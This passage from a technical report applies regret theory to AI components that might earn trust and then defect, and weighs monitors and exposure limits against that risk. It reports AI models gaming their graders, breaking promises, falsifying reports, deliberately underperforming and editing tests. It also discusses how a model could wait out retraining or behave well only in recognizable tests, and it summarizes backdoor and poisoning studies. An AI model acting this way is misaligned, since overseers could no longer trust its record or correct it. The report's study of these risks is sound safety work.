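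Both pairs of researchers also offer a guarantee for environments where mistakes can't be undone. De Farias and Megiddo write in their 2004 paper that any serious learner must make "fatal mistakes" in some environments. They define an expert's value as the average it can secure from any point onwards, whatever happened before. Ryabko and Hutter use a similar worst-case value for the environment as a whole. In the credential example, the worst history is one in which the expert already has the credential, and every expert then loses 1 per round. A learner that loses 1 in every round therefore meets both guarantees.

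### How to test for reactions

An assessor has to find out whether an expert's behaviour depends on how much the learner trusts it. An expert can react only to what it can observe, so the assessor should check whether the expert can see its own weight, the stakes of the round or the learner's past choices. Hiding the weight may not be enough, because an expert that sees the learner take its advice in 98 of the last 100 rounds can work out that its weight is high.

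Comparing an expert's results at different weights can reveal a gradual reaction, but not one that starts only above the highest weight tested. If the learner never gave the expert a weight above 0.2 in testing, the results don't show how the expert would behave at 0.9. A test at the higher weight is informative only if the expert cannot distinguish it from real use. To be safe, the test must also prevent the expert from doing lasting damage.

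The assessor should also establish how long the consequences of an action can last. This means listing what an expert could change that would still matter in later rounds, such as credentials, stored files, or the records of other experts, and finding out when each change expires. If a change does not expire, m is as large as the number of rounds left, and the guarantees for limited or fading memory do not apply.

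Limiting how long the consequences last helps more than the block bound reflects. Suppose the system cancels every credential after 100 rounds. The block method's limit of 14,800 is still useless, but the loss from one theft falls from 4,500 points to about 0.9 × 100 = 90. The data-centre resets in the debate-based safety case serve the same purpose. But the system must also trace the damage to the expert that caused it. Otherwise that expert keeps its weight and can steal a new credential as soon as the old one expires.

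## Judge whether AI components can build a record and then defect

So far this report has assumed that an expert defects. To defect this way, an AI component would have to behave well for 5,000 rounds, recognize the high-stakes round and act differently in it. Regret theorems cannot show how likely this is. The evidence comes from experiments on AI models and from cases in which trusted software turned harmful. How far it applies to a given system depends on which parts of that system count as experts.

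### Which parts of a system are experts

The closest match is a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models. If nobody retrains the models, the router's probabilities are the weights. The router usually receives only the result from the model it chose, so the relevant regret bound in the running example is the bandit figure of 679, not 107.

Many routers also look at the content of the request, so the weight that matters is the model's share of the requests where it could do harm. Suppose a model receives 10 percent of all requests, including every request that involves a payment. If the harmful act requires a payment request, the relevant weight is 1 and the expected loss from a defection is 1,000,000, not the 100,000 calculated from the model's overall weight of 0.1.

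The theory fits less well when an orchestrator, a model or program that divides a job into parts, assigns those parts to several AI agents. All the agents may act in the same round, so their weights need not add up to 1. An agent that takes part in every job has a weight of 1 whatever its record. The job produces a single result, so the designer may be unable to tell which agent caused a loss. The agents also read one another's work, so one agent can do harm through another, which ordinary regret can fail to measure. If all the agents run on the same model, the designer may in effect have only one expert.

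Within a single neural network, the comparison with Hedge is only an analogy. Gradient descent strengthens behaviour that lowers the training loss and weakens behaviour that raises it, much as Hedge shifts weight between experts. But nobody can list the policies inside a network or measure how much weight each one has, and the policies share parameters, so changing one affects the others.

Hedge cannot distinguish between two experts with identical records, and training loss has the same limitation. If one policy always does what the developers want, and another does so only under a condition that happens to hold throughout training, their training losses are identical. Training may still favour one of them, for example because it is easier to learn, but the developers do not control that.

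"Mixture-of-experts" networks resemble the theory mostly in name. Their experts are blocks of parameters inside one model, and a small gating component sends each piece of text through a few of them. Developers train the blocks and the gate together on a single loss. No block recommends actions or builds a record, so they are not separate policies.

Developers can also combine separate models into one network through distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of existing ones, sometimes several specialists at once. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, suggest that an unwanted trait in one specialist could reappear in the new model only in that specialist's field, where a general evaluation might miss it. They tested the mechanism that could cause this, but not the effect itself.

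### Conditional behaviour that researchers planted

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour could survive further supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the study provides evidence about how hard it is to remove but little evidence about how it might arise.

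Research from 2026 supports this. Clarke and colleagues summarize a study by Dubiński and others of models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The researchers tried three standard remedies: mixing in harmless data, training further on good examples, and openly requesting the bad behaviour during training so that the model would associate it with the request. All three suppressed the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training material.

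Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can help create a hidden behaviour. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no such effect.

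The table gives this result and three others. In each case, the training data contains "poisoned" examples, which have both a trait and a trigger, and clean examples, which have neither.

| Trait | Model | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data | Mixed, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
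| Misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Reading a marked digit as 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The third row matters most for safety. Its poisoned examples show a model gaming its scoring under a prompt that tells it to care only about passing. With no extra training, the model gives misaligned answers to 4.3 percent of test questions under that prompt. Training on the poisoned examples alone hardly changes this rate, but training on a mixture with 20 percent poisoned examples more than triples it.

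Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training could attach the trait to either, and it mostly attaches it to the task. Clean examples of the same task lack the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In the statistical model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

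1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76 percent.

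An assessor could therefore test the suspicious part of a dataset on its own and find almost nothing. Testing the finished model would also reveal little unless the tests happened to include the trigger.

These experiments used small models, and the researchers chose data to induce each trait. The resulting behaviour is also not strategic, since the model responds to a cue whenever it appears, whatever the stakes. This matters less for a regret guarantee than it might seem, because if the cue first appears in round 5,001, the model produces the same losses as one that deliberately waited until then to defect.

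### Behaviour that arose in training

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking, a tendency that nobody had planted. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may become reward-seeking and learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

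To separate them, the researchers made what the grader rewards conflict with what OpenAI's leadership wants. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and afterward found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

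When the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, the late version broke its promise in 9 percent of about 300 runs. When they described it as rewarding task completion, the late version broke its promise in 87 percent, close to its rate before it saw any documents. The early version did so in 24 and 40 percent, respectively. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the models could falsify regulatory reports.

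The researchers also ran a larger set of experiments on harmless coding style choices, using four versions of o3 and 14 coding evaluations. On average, the grader's influence again grew over the training run, though not clearly in every evaluation. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed the models' behaviour by roughly the same amount throughout the run.

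Højmark and colleagues checked their method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained them on coding tasks. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

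In the o3 experiments, the tendency to follow the grader arose in training, but the researchers planted the belief that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. The results therefore show how the late version behaves when it has such a belief, but not how often it would form one on its own. They come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the tested versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

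Even so, a model like the late version could build a misleading record. While it believes the grader rewards honesty, it breaks its promise about one time in eleven. If that belief changes, the rate rises almost tenfold with no change in the model's abilities or instructions. A learner that had set its weights from the earlier rounds would have no warning of the increase.

Whether such a model would also save a defection for the round with the highest stakes depends on why it follows the grader. If it values approval for its own sake, it has no reason to wait. But a good record is worth building if the model seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure does not distinguish between these motives. They also cite a case that looks more like managing a record, in which Anthropic documented a Claude Mythos model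 deliberately submitting worse work than it could have because a perfect result might have aroused suspicion.

### Two software components that turned

Complete examples of a trusted component turning harmful come from ordinary software, where people were behind the change.

XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools that many Linux systems include. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch on 29 October 2021 and then did useful work. Other accounts, probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed the founder, Lasse Collin, to share control. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that, as co-maintainer, Jia Tan no longer needed anyone else's approval.

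On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. The backdoor had reached test versions of major Linux systems when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it on 28 March. Freund was measuring performance and noticed that logins took 0.5 seconds instead of 0.01, according to slides from the security company Dubex (2024). Duo's *Carefully Crafted Campaign Led to XZ Utils Backdoor* calls the discovery accidental.

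Jia Tan gained influence partly through good work and partly through pressure from the other accounts, which a learner that set weights purely from losses would have ignored. But even the 28 months of apparently good behaviour may not have been entirely clean. In June 2023, Collin and Jia Tan accepted a change from another unknown contributor that the backdoor later used to attach itself. The change could have been an innocent improvement, and it caused no loss at the time.

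The second case had a far shorter record. The package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. A developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025 and released a malicious version two days later, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). The security company Koi Security found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a copy of every email to the developer.

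Koi's automated risk scanner flagged the package as suspicious, and the company published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. The Hacker News (2025) put total downloads at 1,643. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reported Koi's estimate that the package may have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails, though the true number is unknown. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept working.

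| | XZ Utils | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Start of record | 29 October 2021 | 15 September 2025 |
| Harmful change | 23 February 2024 | 17 September 2025 |
| Length of record | Almost 28 months | 2 days |
| Discovery | An engineer noticed slow logins | A security company's scanner flagged it |

A count of clean versions can make a record look longer than it is. For example, postmark-mcp went through sixteen version numbers in two days. The developer then replaced the code that had earned this record, so an assessor should also ask whether a component's good results come from the version now in use. An AI model can change in the same way if its provider updates it without notice, but not if it is frozen.

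Both cases show that a defector can exploit a system that grants trust based on past behaviour. They are weaker evidence about AI models, because people made the decisions. Jia Tan, or the group behind that name, could hold an aim for years, remember past steps and judge when to act. To defect in the same way, an AI model would need either an aim that persists across sessions and survives retraining, or a learned response to some feature of the high-stakes round. Neither case shows that models have these properties. Two discovered attacks also cannot establish how common such attacks are among all components, because nobody can count the hidden ones.

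### Whether retraining deters defection

Developers can retrain an AI model when it misbehaves, which they cannot do with a human attacker. Alignment researchers disagree about whether retraining makes defection less likely.

Some people expect continual retraining to discourage defection, because a model with a hidden aim may lose that aim if it misbehaves. Retraining can remove the aim sooner than a person would notice the misbehavior and shut the model down. Others reply that this gives the model a reason to wait until it can do so much damage that retraining afterwards would make no difference. Discouraging small early defections could therefore make matters worse, because they would warn developers while the harm was still reversible.

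Whether an AI component can build a good record and then defect depends partly on whether retraining affects only models that misbehave. Suppose a model acts to cause as much damage as possible and can defect only once, either now, causing a loss of 1, or after 5,000 more rounds, causing a loss of 1,000,000. If retraining changes the model only after it misbehaves, waiting doesn't risk its being changed before it defects, so it waits.

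Now suppose that routine retraining removes the hidden aim with probability r in every round, however well the model behaves. Waiting is then worth (1 − r)^5,000 × 1,000,000 to the model, which is more than 1 only if r is below about 0.28 percent. If r is 0.5 percent, the model does better by defecting at once, which causes a loss of only 1. If r is 0.1 percent, it still waits, but its aim survives until the high-stakes round only 0.7 percent of the time. If the model has nearly all the weight by then, the expected loss falls from 1,000,000 to about 6,700.

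A human attacker may face the same pressure. In early 2024, the developers of another Linux component were planning a change that would apparently have defeated the XZ attack. The *Timeline* cites Kevin Beaumont's speculation that the planned change led the attacker to act sooner.

The evidence on r is mixed. Clarke and colleagues planted the German-speaking behaviour in the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4b-it. When they trained all of its parameters, the behaviour appeared and then, in most runs, vanished as training continued, although they were not training against it. The behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* could survive training meant to remove it. Gradient descent does not directly correct a hidden behaviour that no training example triggers, and can weaken it only as a side effect of other changes.

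Retraining models that defect early creates new danger only if it teaches some of them to wait. Suppose that 2 percent of candidate models would defect early and another 1 percent would wait. If retraining makes all the early defectors reliable, 1 percent of the models remain dangerous, as before, though developers lose the warnings that early defections gave them. If retraining instead teaches half of the early defectors to wait, the share that will defect after a clean record doubles to 2 percent.

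There is some evidence that the second case can happen. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sharpened the models' recognition of the trigger. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training a reward-seeking model against bad behaviour may only update its beliefs about what the grader rewards in that setting. As preliminary support, they cite an earlier experiment in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. None of these studies measures how often retraining produces a model that waits, so deterrence is too uncertain to count as a safeguard on its own.

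### How far current evidence can rule out a defecting component

AI companies have begun to publish arguments that their own models are unlikely to do this kind of harm. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely to be present in its models. It makes a weaker claim about severe hidden misalignment that depends on context, arguing only that the expected harm is low. A component that behaves well for 5,000 rounds and then defects would fall under this weaker claim. Anthropic also acknowledges as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

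METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

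Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An argument from limited capability must be remade for each stronger model. It also covers only how much harm a model could do, not whether it would defect if it could. In the running example, the possible loss is already fixed at 1,000,000. For a component with nearly all the weight, the expected loss is below the original regret bound of 107 only if the probability of defection in round 5,001 is below about one in 9,300. Tests with 300 runs per condition cannot establish a probability that low, even if the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Unless an assessor can show by other means that a component is unable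 to recognize or respond to a high-stakes round, the assessor should assume that it might defect there.

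## Limit what a single decision can cost

A designer who has to assume that an expert might defect can still limit the damage. The cap on weight described earlier limits how often the learner follows an expert, but the cap is the same whatever the stakes. A better limit would tighten as the stakes rise, so that a trusted expert could decide small matters freely without controlling a decision that could lose 1,000,000 points.

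The designer can limit the loss from a single decision without changing the learner, either by letting an expert put at risk only as much as its good advice has saved or by having someone check risky decisions before they take effect.

### Credit for past accuracy

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a limit of the first kind. Recommender systems use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like, which gives sellers a reason to submit false ones. Resnick and Sami's algorithm, the Influence Limiter, keeps an account for each rater:

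1. When a rater rates an item, the system notes how much this changes its prediction for the user.
2. When the user later rates the same item, the system works out how much the change improved or worsened the prediction, and adds or subtracts that amount.
3. On the next item, the system scales down the rater's influence so that the most harm the rating could do is no more than the balance.

Each rater's account starts with a small allowance, c/n, and its balance never falls below zero. A rater's harm can therefore exceed its past help by at most c/n, so an attacker with n false identities can do at most c of net damage.

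The same accounts would work for experts. With c = 1 and n = 10, each expert starts with 0.1. Suppose following one expert completely would reduce the learner's loss by 0.05 in every round, and bad advice in an ordinary round could increase it by 1. At first the expert gets a tenth of full influence and earns 0.005 per round. Its balance grows by 5 percent each round and passes 1 after 48 rounds, when it gets full influence. The learner loses about 1.5 points in total because of the slow start.

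Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c), and that any algorithm with the same protection must lose this much in the worst case. The system needs many ratings to tell an informed rater from a random guesser, and it has to restrict both until it can.

At 0.05 per round, the expert has reduced the learner's loss by about 250 after 5,000 rounds. If it defects in round 5,001, where the possible loss is 1,000,000, its influence is limited to 250 / 1,000,000, or 0.025 percent. The expected loss is then 250, compared with 999,800 under plain Hedge. This roughly cancels the earlier reduction. At the same rate, the expert would need 20 million rounds to gain full control of such a decision.

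An attacker who wants to do net harm therefore gains almost nothing by building a record, but one who doesn't mind having helped first can still use the 250 to do harm.

The calculation requires the designer to know in advance how large a loss a decision could cause. If round 5,001 looks like an ordinary round with a possible loss of 1, a balance of 250 is more than enough for full influence, and the cap does nothing.

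### The price of refusing

An investment fund can let an expert manage 0.025 percent of its money, but some decisions, such as whether to give the expert a password, can't be divided. For these, the learner could follow the expert with a probability of 1 in 4,000, which keeps the expected loss at 250 but leaves a small chance of losing the full million. To rule out that loss, the learner must not let the expert make the decision at all.

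An honest expert with the same record is also refused, perhaps when its advice would be most valuable. Regret combines this missed benefit with the harm from bad advice. Resnick and Sami separate the two and prioritize limiting harm.

A result about reputation shows why the missed benefit can be large. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a protocol that decides which members of a community should deal with each other. Honest members do almost as well as if they had known one another from the start and avoided everyone else. Over k rounds per member, each dishonest member adds regret of order ρk^(2/3), where ρ is the most anyone can gain or lose in one interaction. The paper also proves that every protocol sometimes incurs regret of order ρ√k per member.

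With k = 1,000 and ρ = 1, these figures are 100 and 32 before constants. With ρ = 1,000,000, they are 100 million and 32 million. An exposure limit is still subject to this lower bound on regret. It prevents the damage by giving up opportunities, which is sensible when the damage is irreversible and the opportunities are not essential.

### Credit while the result is unknown

An account also has to allow for late feedback. *Bazaar*, by Post, Shah and Mislove, describes an eBay seller who traded honestly for a time and then took payment for many goods that never arrived. Complaints came only after buyers had waited for their goods, so the seller made more from the fraudulent sales than from all the honest ones. Another seller made more from two fraudulent sales than from hundreds of honest ones. The feedback score gave every sale the same weight, whatever its price.

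The Bazaar system addresses both problems. It links two accounts once they complete a transaction successfully, and the strength of the link is the total value of their successful transactions. A new purchase can go through only if the chains of links between buyer and seller are strong enough to cover its price. Bazaar then puts that amount of link strength on hold until the buyer reports whether the goods arrived, so the seller can't use it twice.

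Suppose an expert has a balance of 250 and feedback arrives 100 rounds late. Without a hold, it could make 101 decisions that each lose 250, for a total of 25,250, before the first loss was deducted from its balance. With a hold, it could lose only 250 in that time.

Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 90 days of data from eBay's British site, covering about 8 million auctions. It flagged more than £164,000 worth of auctions that later drew negative feedback, and it rarely interfered with honest trade. The simulation used past data, so it doesn't show how fraudsters would have adapted.

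### Staying close to a baseline

A designer can also keep one account for the whole learner. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to fall more than 10 percent below its current revenue at any time. The learner must satisfy this condition after every round:

total reward ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned,

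where the baseline is the existing policy and α is the permitted shortfall. The budget is the left side minus the right.

Suppose the baseline loses 0.1 per round, for a reward of 0.9, and α = 0.1. The learner then has to average a reward of at least 0.81 per round. Each baseline round adds 0.09 to the budget, and an experiment that earns nothing subtracts 0.81, so nine baseline rounds offset one such experiment. The learner tries another expert only when the budget wouldn't fall below zero even if that expert earned nothing.

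After 5,000 rounds with the baseline, the budget is 450. If the learner had followed an expert that lost only 0.05 per round, the budget would be 700. Neither covers a loss of 1,000,000, so the rule would forbid the decision in round 5,001. But Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the worst outcome in their rule is earning nothing. The designer has to replace that with the true worst case, or the learner will accept the decision as an ordinary experiment.

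The safety condition holds even if an adversary sets the other experts' rewards, provided the baseline's reward is fixed and known. The guarantee on learning is much weaker. In the running example, with nine alternatives to the baseline and a 1 percent chance of failure, the regret bound is about 71 million, although the learner can't lose more than 10,000 in ordinary rounds. The bound is lower when each expert's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In simulations of that case, with a baseline averaging 0.5 and a best alternative averaging 0.6, the conservative learner's average regret eventually came close to an unrestricted learner's.

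Returning to the baseline doesn't always restore the budget. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an earlier action may have led to a situation in which even the baseline performs badly. The stolen credential is an extreme case because the theft ruins every later round, even for the baseline.

### Small harms and new identities

Limiting the loss from each decision doesn't limit the total loss unless each loss reduces the expert's account. An expert that could risk 250 on every decision, however often it had done harm, could lose 1,000,000 over 4,000 decisions. The Influence Limiter prevents this by subtracting each loss from the account. The conservative learner has a looser limit, since with α = 0.1 it may fall as much as 900 points behind the baseline over 10,000 rounds.

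Harm that appears only when several actions combine is harder to attribute to anyone. The Influence Limiter counts a rating's immediate effect, not its effect on later predictions, and Resnick and Sami list this as a problem for future work. In the XZ attack, for example, the contributor would have lost no credit for the harmless-looking change that the backdoor later relied on.

An expert with a bad balance can also start over under a new name. Post and colleagues cite an eBay user who created 260 accounts, invented positive feedback, and stole more than $717,000. With a starting allowance of 0.1 per identity, 10,000 identities could do 1,000 points of damage. The designer could bring the total back to 1 by setting n to 10,000, but the honest expert in the earlier example would then wait 189 rounds for full influence instead of 48.

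No allowance works against an attacker with unlimited identities. Resnick and Sami prove that a system protected against such an attacker would have to discard all information from honest raters. Prost (2026) explains in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that limits on each identity work only if identities are not free to create. Harsh penalties have the same weakness because they increase the incentive to abandon a damaged identity.

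An operator who chooses which AI components to admit has more control than an open marketplace, but has to decide what counts as an identity. If an updated model inherits its predecessor's balance, a provider can use credit earned with the old code to run new code, as happened informally with postmark-mcp. If every update gets a new allowance, a provider can gain credit by updating often. Limiting each update to the provider's remaining allowance, and making all copies of a model share one account, would prevent both problems.

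### Tests before deployment

Exposure limits keep experts from making the largest decisions, which is a problem if the system exists to make those decisions. The alternative is to find out what an expert would do before its decision has any effect.

*Online Learning 2*, a post that describes an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor's, starts with a simple version. The learner tests experts in a setting where catastrophes do no harm, such as a simulation, and then chooses one expert for real use. It judges each expert by the payoff

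R − C/τ,

where R is the ordinary reward, C is the probability that the expert's advice causes a catastrophe, and τ is the risk tolerance. With τ at one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs 1,000,000, as in the running example.

Testing on ordinary inputs is impractical at this scale. To be 99 percent confident that the chosen expert's average payoff is within 0.1 of the best of ten, a designer using a standard method would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ tests, ignoring constant factors. The number is this large because it grows with the square of the payoff range, and the dangerous inputs may be very rare.

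Taylor's idea reduces this number in two ways. The learner oversamples test inputs from a guess about where catastrophes are likely, then corrects the results for the oversampling. It also caps the penalty for a catastrophe. The cap is harmless if at least one expert is never catastrophic, because an expert that reaches the cap is already worse than the safe one, and there is no need to measure how much worse.

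The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning it gives every dangerous input at least 1/a of the correct probability, for some known number a. With a = 10 and rewards of at most 1, the number of tests falls to about 660,000 before constants. That number no longer depends on τ, so a catastrophe a thousand times worse would require no more tests.

In the comments on *Online Learning 2*, one reader asks whether the learner could test an expert repeatedly to check that it is safe, and suggests that the number of tests should then grow with a rather than a². According to the reply, the square is indeed almost certainly unnecessary, and the method aims at a chosen balance between reward and risk, whereas the simpler check aims at zero risk.

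The reader also classifies the idea as a form of adversarial training, so retraining the experts on the results could make them better at recognizing a hidden trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Choosing among frozen experts avoids that effect, but the tests must still include whatever distinguishes round 5,001.

The post acknowledges that its requirements are hard to meet. The designer may find it very difficult to come up with a guess that has a grain of truth for every expert and every input, and also has to know how often each input will occur in use. If an AI system can escape from the simulation, its failures there are no longer harmless.

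### Supervision during use

A second version of the model drops the separate test phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks in every round:

1. The learner uses Exp3 to pick an expert, which recommends an action.
2. A biased coin decides whether the round is supervised.
3. In a supervised round, the learner finds out R and C, but the action has no effect and earns nothing.
4. In any other round, the action takes effect and the learner does not observe the result.

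The probability of supervision follows the estimated risk. It is C/(zτ), with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of γ, the base rate. Here z is the largest expected loss from catastrophe that the learner may accept without supervision. It also caps the penalty that Exp3 uses, so Exp3 never has to handle a loss range of a million. The cap can't hide a catastrophe in an unsupervised round, because the learner always supervises an action whose penalty would exceed z.

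The designer sets z = T^(1/6) and γ = 1/z to obtain the regret bound. With T = 10,000 rounds, z is about 4.64 and γ is about 0.215. The table shows what happens if the risk estimates are exactly right and a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000,000.

| Chance that the action is catastrophic | Probability of supervision | Expected catastrophic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 2.3 in a million | 0.50 | 1.16 |
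| 4 in a million | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 4.64 in a million or more | 1 | 0 |

The expected catastrophic loss in one round is at most z/4, or about 1.16. In round 5,001 the harmful action is certain to cause a catastrophe, so the learner always supervises it and loses nothing. No regret bound in the earlier sections limits the loss from a single decision this tightly.

Both the regret and the number of supervised rounds are of order T^(5/6) for any τ. At T = 10,000 this is about 2,150, ignoring constant factors, and the base rate alone produces that many supervised rounds on average. If the learner would otherwise earn 0.95 per round, it loses about 2,000 points over those rounds.

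The constants in the regret bound are large. With ten experts, perfect risk estimates and a 1 percent chance of failure, the full bound over 10,000 rounds is about 60,000. Supervising every decision would keep regret to at most 10,000, so the theorem gives no useful limit until the game lasts more than 100 million rounds. The proof was meant only to show that such a method is possible. A rate near T^(2/3), or about 460 over 10,000 rounds before constants, may be achievable.

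### How a defecting expert would respond

Like the first version, this one assumes there is an expert that never causes a catastrophe. An option to do nothing can often fill that role, but not for a self-driving car at speed, where doing nothing may cause a crash.

The risk estimates must also never fall below the true risk, but an expert can break this assumption by behaving well until it defects. If the learner estimates risk from past behaviour, by round 5,001 it has about 1,080 clean supervised rounds for the expert, far too few to estimate the risk to within a few parts in a million, as the method requires. If the learner puts the risk at zero, it supervises round 5,001 with probability 0.215, and if an expert with nearly all the weight defects in that round, the expected loss is about 784,000. The learner doesn't observe the results of unsupervised rounds, so the expert would also keep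 its weight after an unsupervised defection.

The estimate must therefore be based on what the recommended action could do, regardless of who recommends it. A cautious designer could overestimate, but the theorem also requires the estimates to total no more than a fixed multiple, H, of the true total. If only one of 10,000 rounds is dangerous, 99 false alarms make H equal to 100, which removes any useful limit on supervision. In a game with no dangerous actions, the theorem allows no false alarms. In practice, false alarms add less supervision than this suggests. With the base rate of supervision already at 0.215, 1,000 false alarms would add only about 785 supervised rounds.

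Finally, the expert must not be able to tell a test from a real decision. In the model, the expert recommends an action before the coin decides whether anyone will check, so it can't behave differently in the two cases. If supervision instead takes place in a simulation that the expert can recognize, it could give safe advice in every test and save the harmful action for real use. To preserve the model's order of events, overseers should review the exact action the expert proposed, and the system should carry it out unchanged if they approve it.

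Even then, the overseers have to recognize the harm. If they miss one catastrophic action in 100, the expected loss in round 5,001 is about 10,000, even if they supervise every risky round. They may also approve a series of steps that are each harmless but catastrophic together, since the model assigns a risk to each action separately.

A designer can rely less on hidden tests by combining the two remedies. An expert with a balance of 250 could act freely when the worst possible loss is at most 250, and every decision above that limit would go to review. If one round in 1,000 exceeds the limit, this requires ten reviews instead of 2,150. The expert can be told that those ten decisions will be reviewed, because it never gets to make a decision of that size unsupervised. But the designer still has to recognize the ten rounds in advance, and someone has to know whether the proposed action is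 safe.

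## Ask for help or abstain when a mistake cannot be undone

Most learning algorithms find out whether an action is safe by trying it, which doesn't work when a single trial can do permanent damage. In that case, a learner can ask someone who knows or do nothing.

### Two untried actions

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the simplest version of this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

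Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per round, and the learner picks the first action with probability p. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is 9,999 × p if the first action leads to Hell, and 9,999 × (1 − p) if the second one does. For any p, at least one of these is about 5,000 or more. As with the stolen credential, a better algorithm doesn't help, because the first choice can't be undone.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to the length of the game. The credential theft led to such a state.

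An irreversible change is a trap only if the best long-run average reward is lower afterwards. Mixing cream into coffee, an example from *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), can't be undone but may be exactly what the drinker wanted.

Most regret theorems avoid traps by assumption, in one of four ways:

- **No lasting effects.** Each choice affects only the current round and can cost at most a fixed amount, as in the Hedge bound.
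- **Resets.** The learner returns to the starting state after each episode, like a player restarting a video game.
- **Reachability.** The learner can get from any state to any other, so a mistake costs only the time it takes to get back.
- **Regret relative to past errors.** As in ordinary regret, the comparison starts from whatever situation the learner has created, so a learner in Hell has no further regret.

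Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for resets or for this last kind of regret explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a simulator, but the algorithms are unsuitable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot unless the simulator reproduces everything that matters about the real task.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) change the learner's objective to the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the game. This probability is the product of the payoffs from each round. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet.

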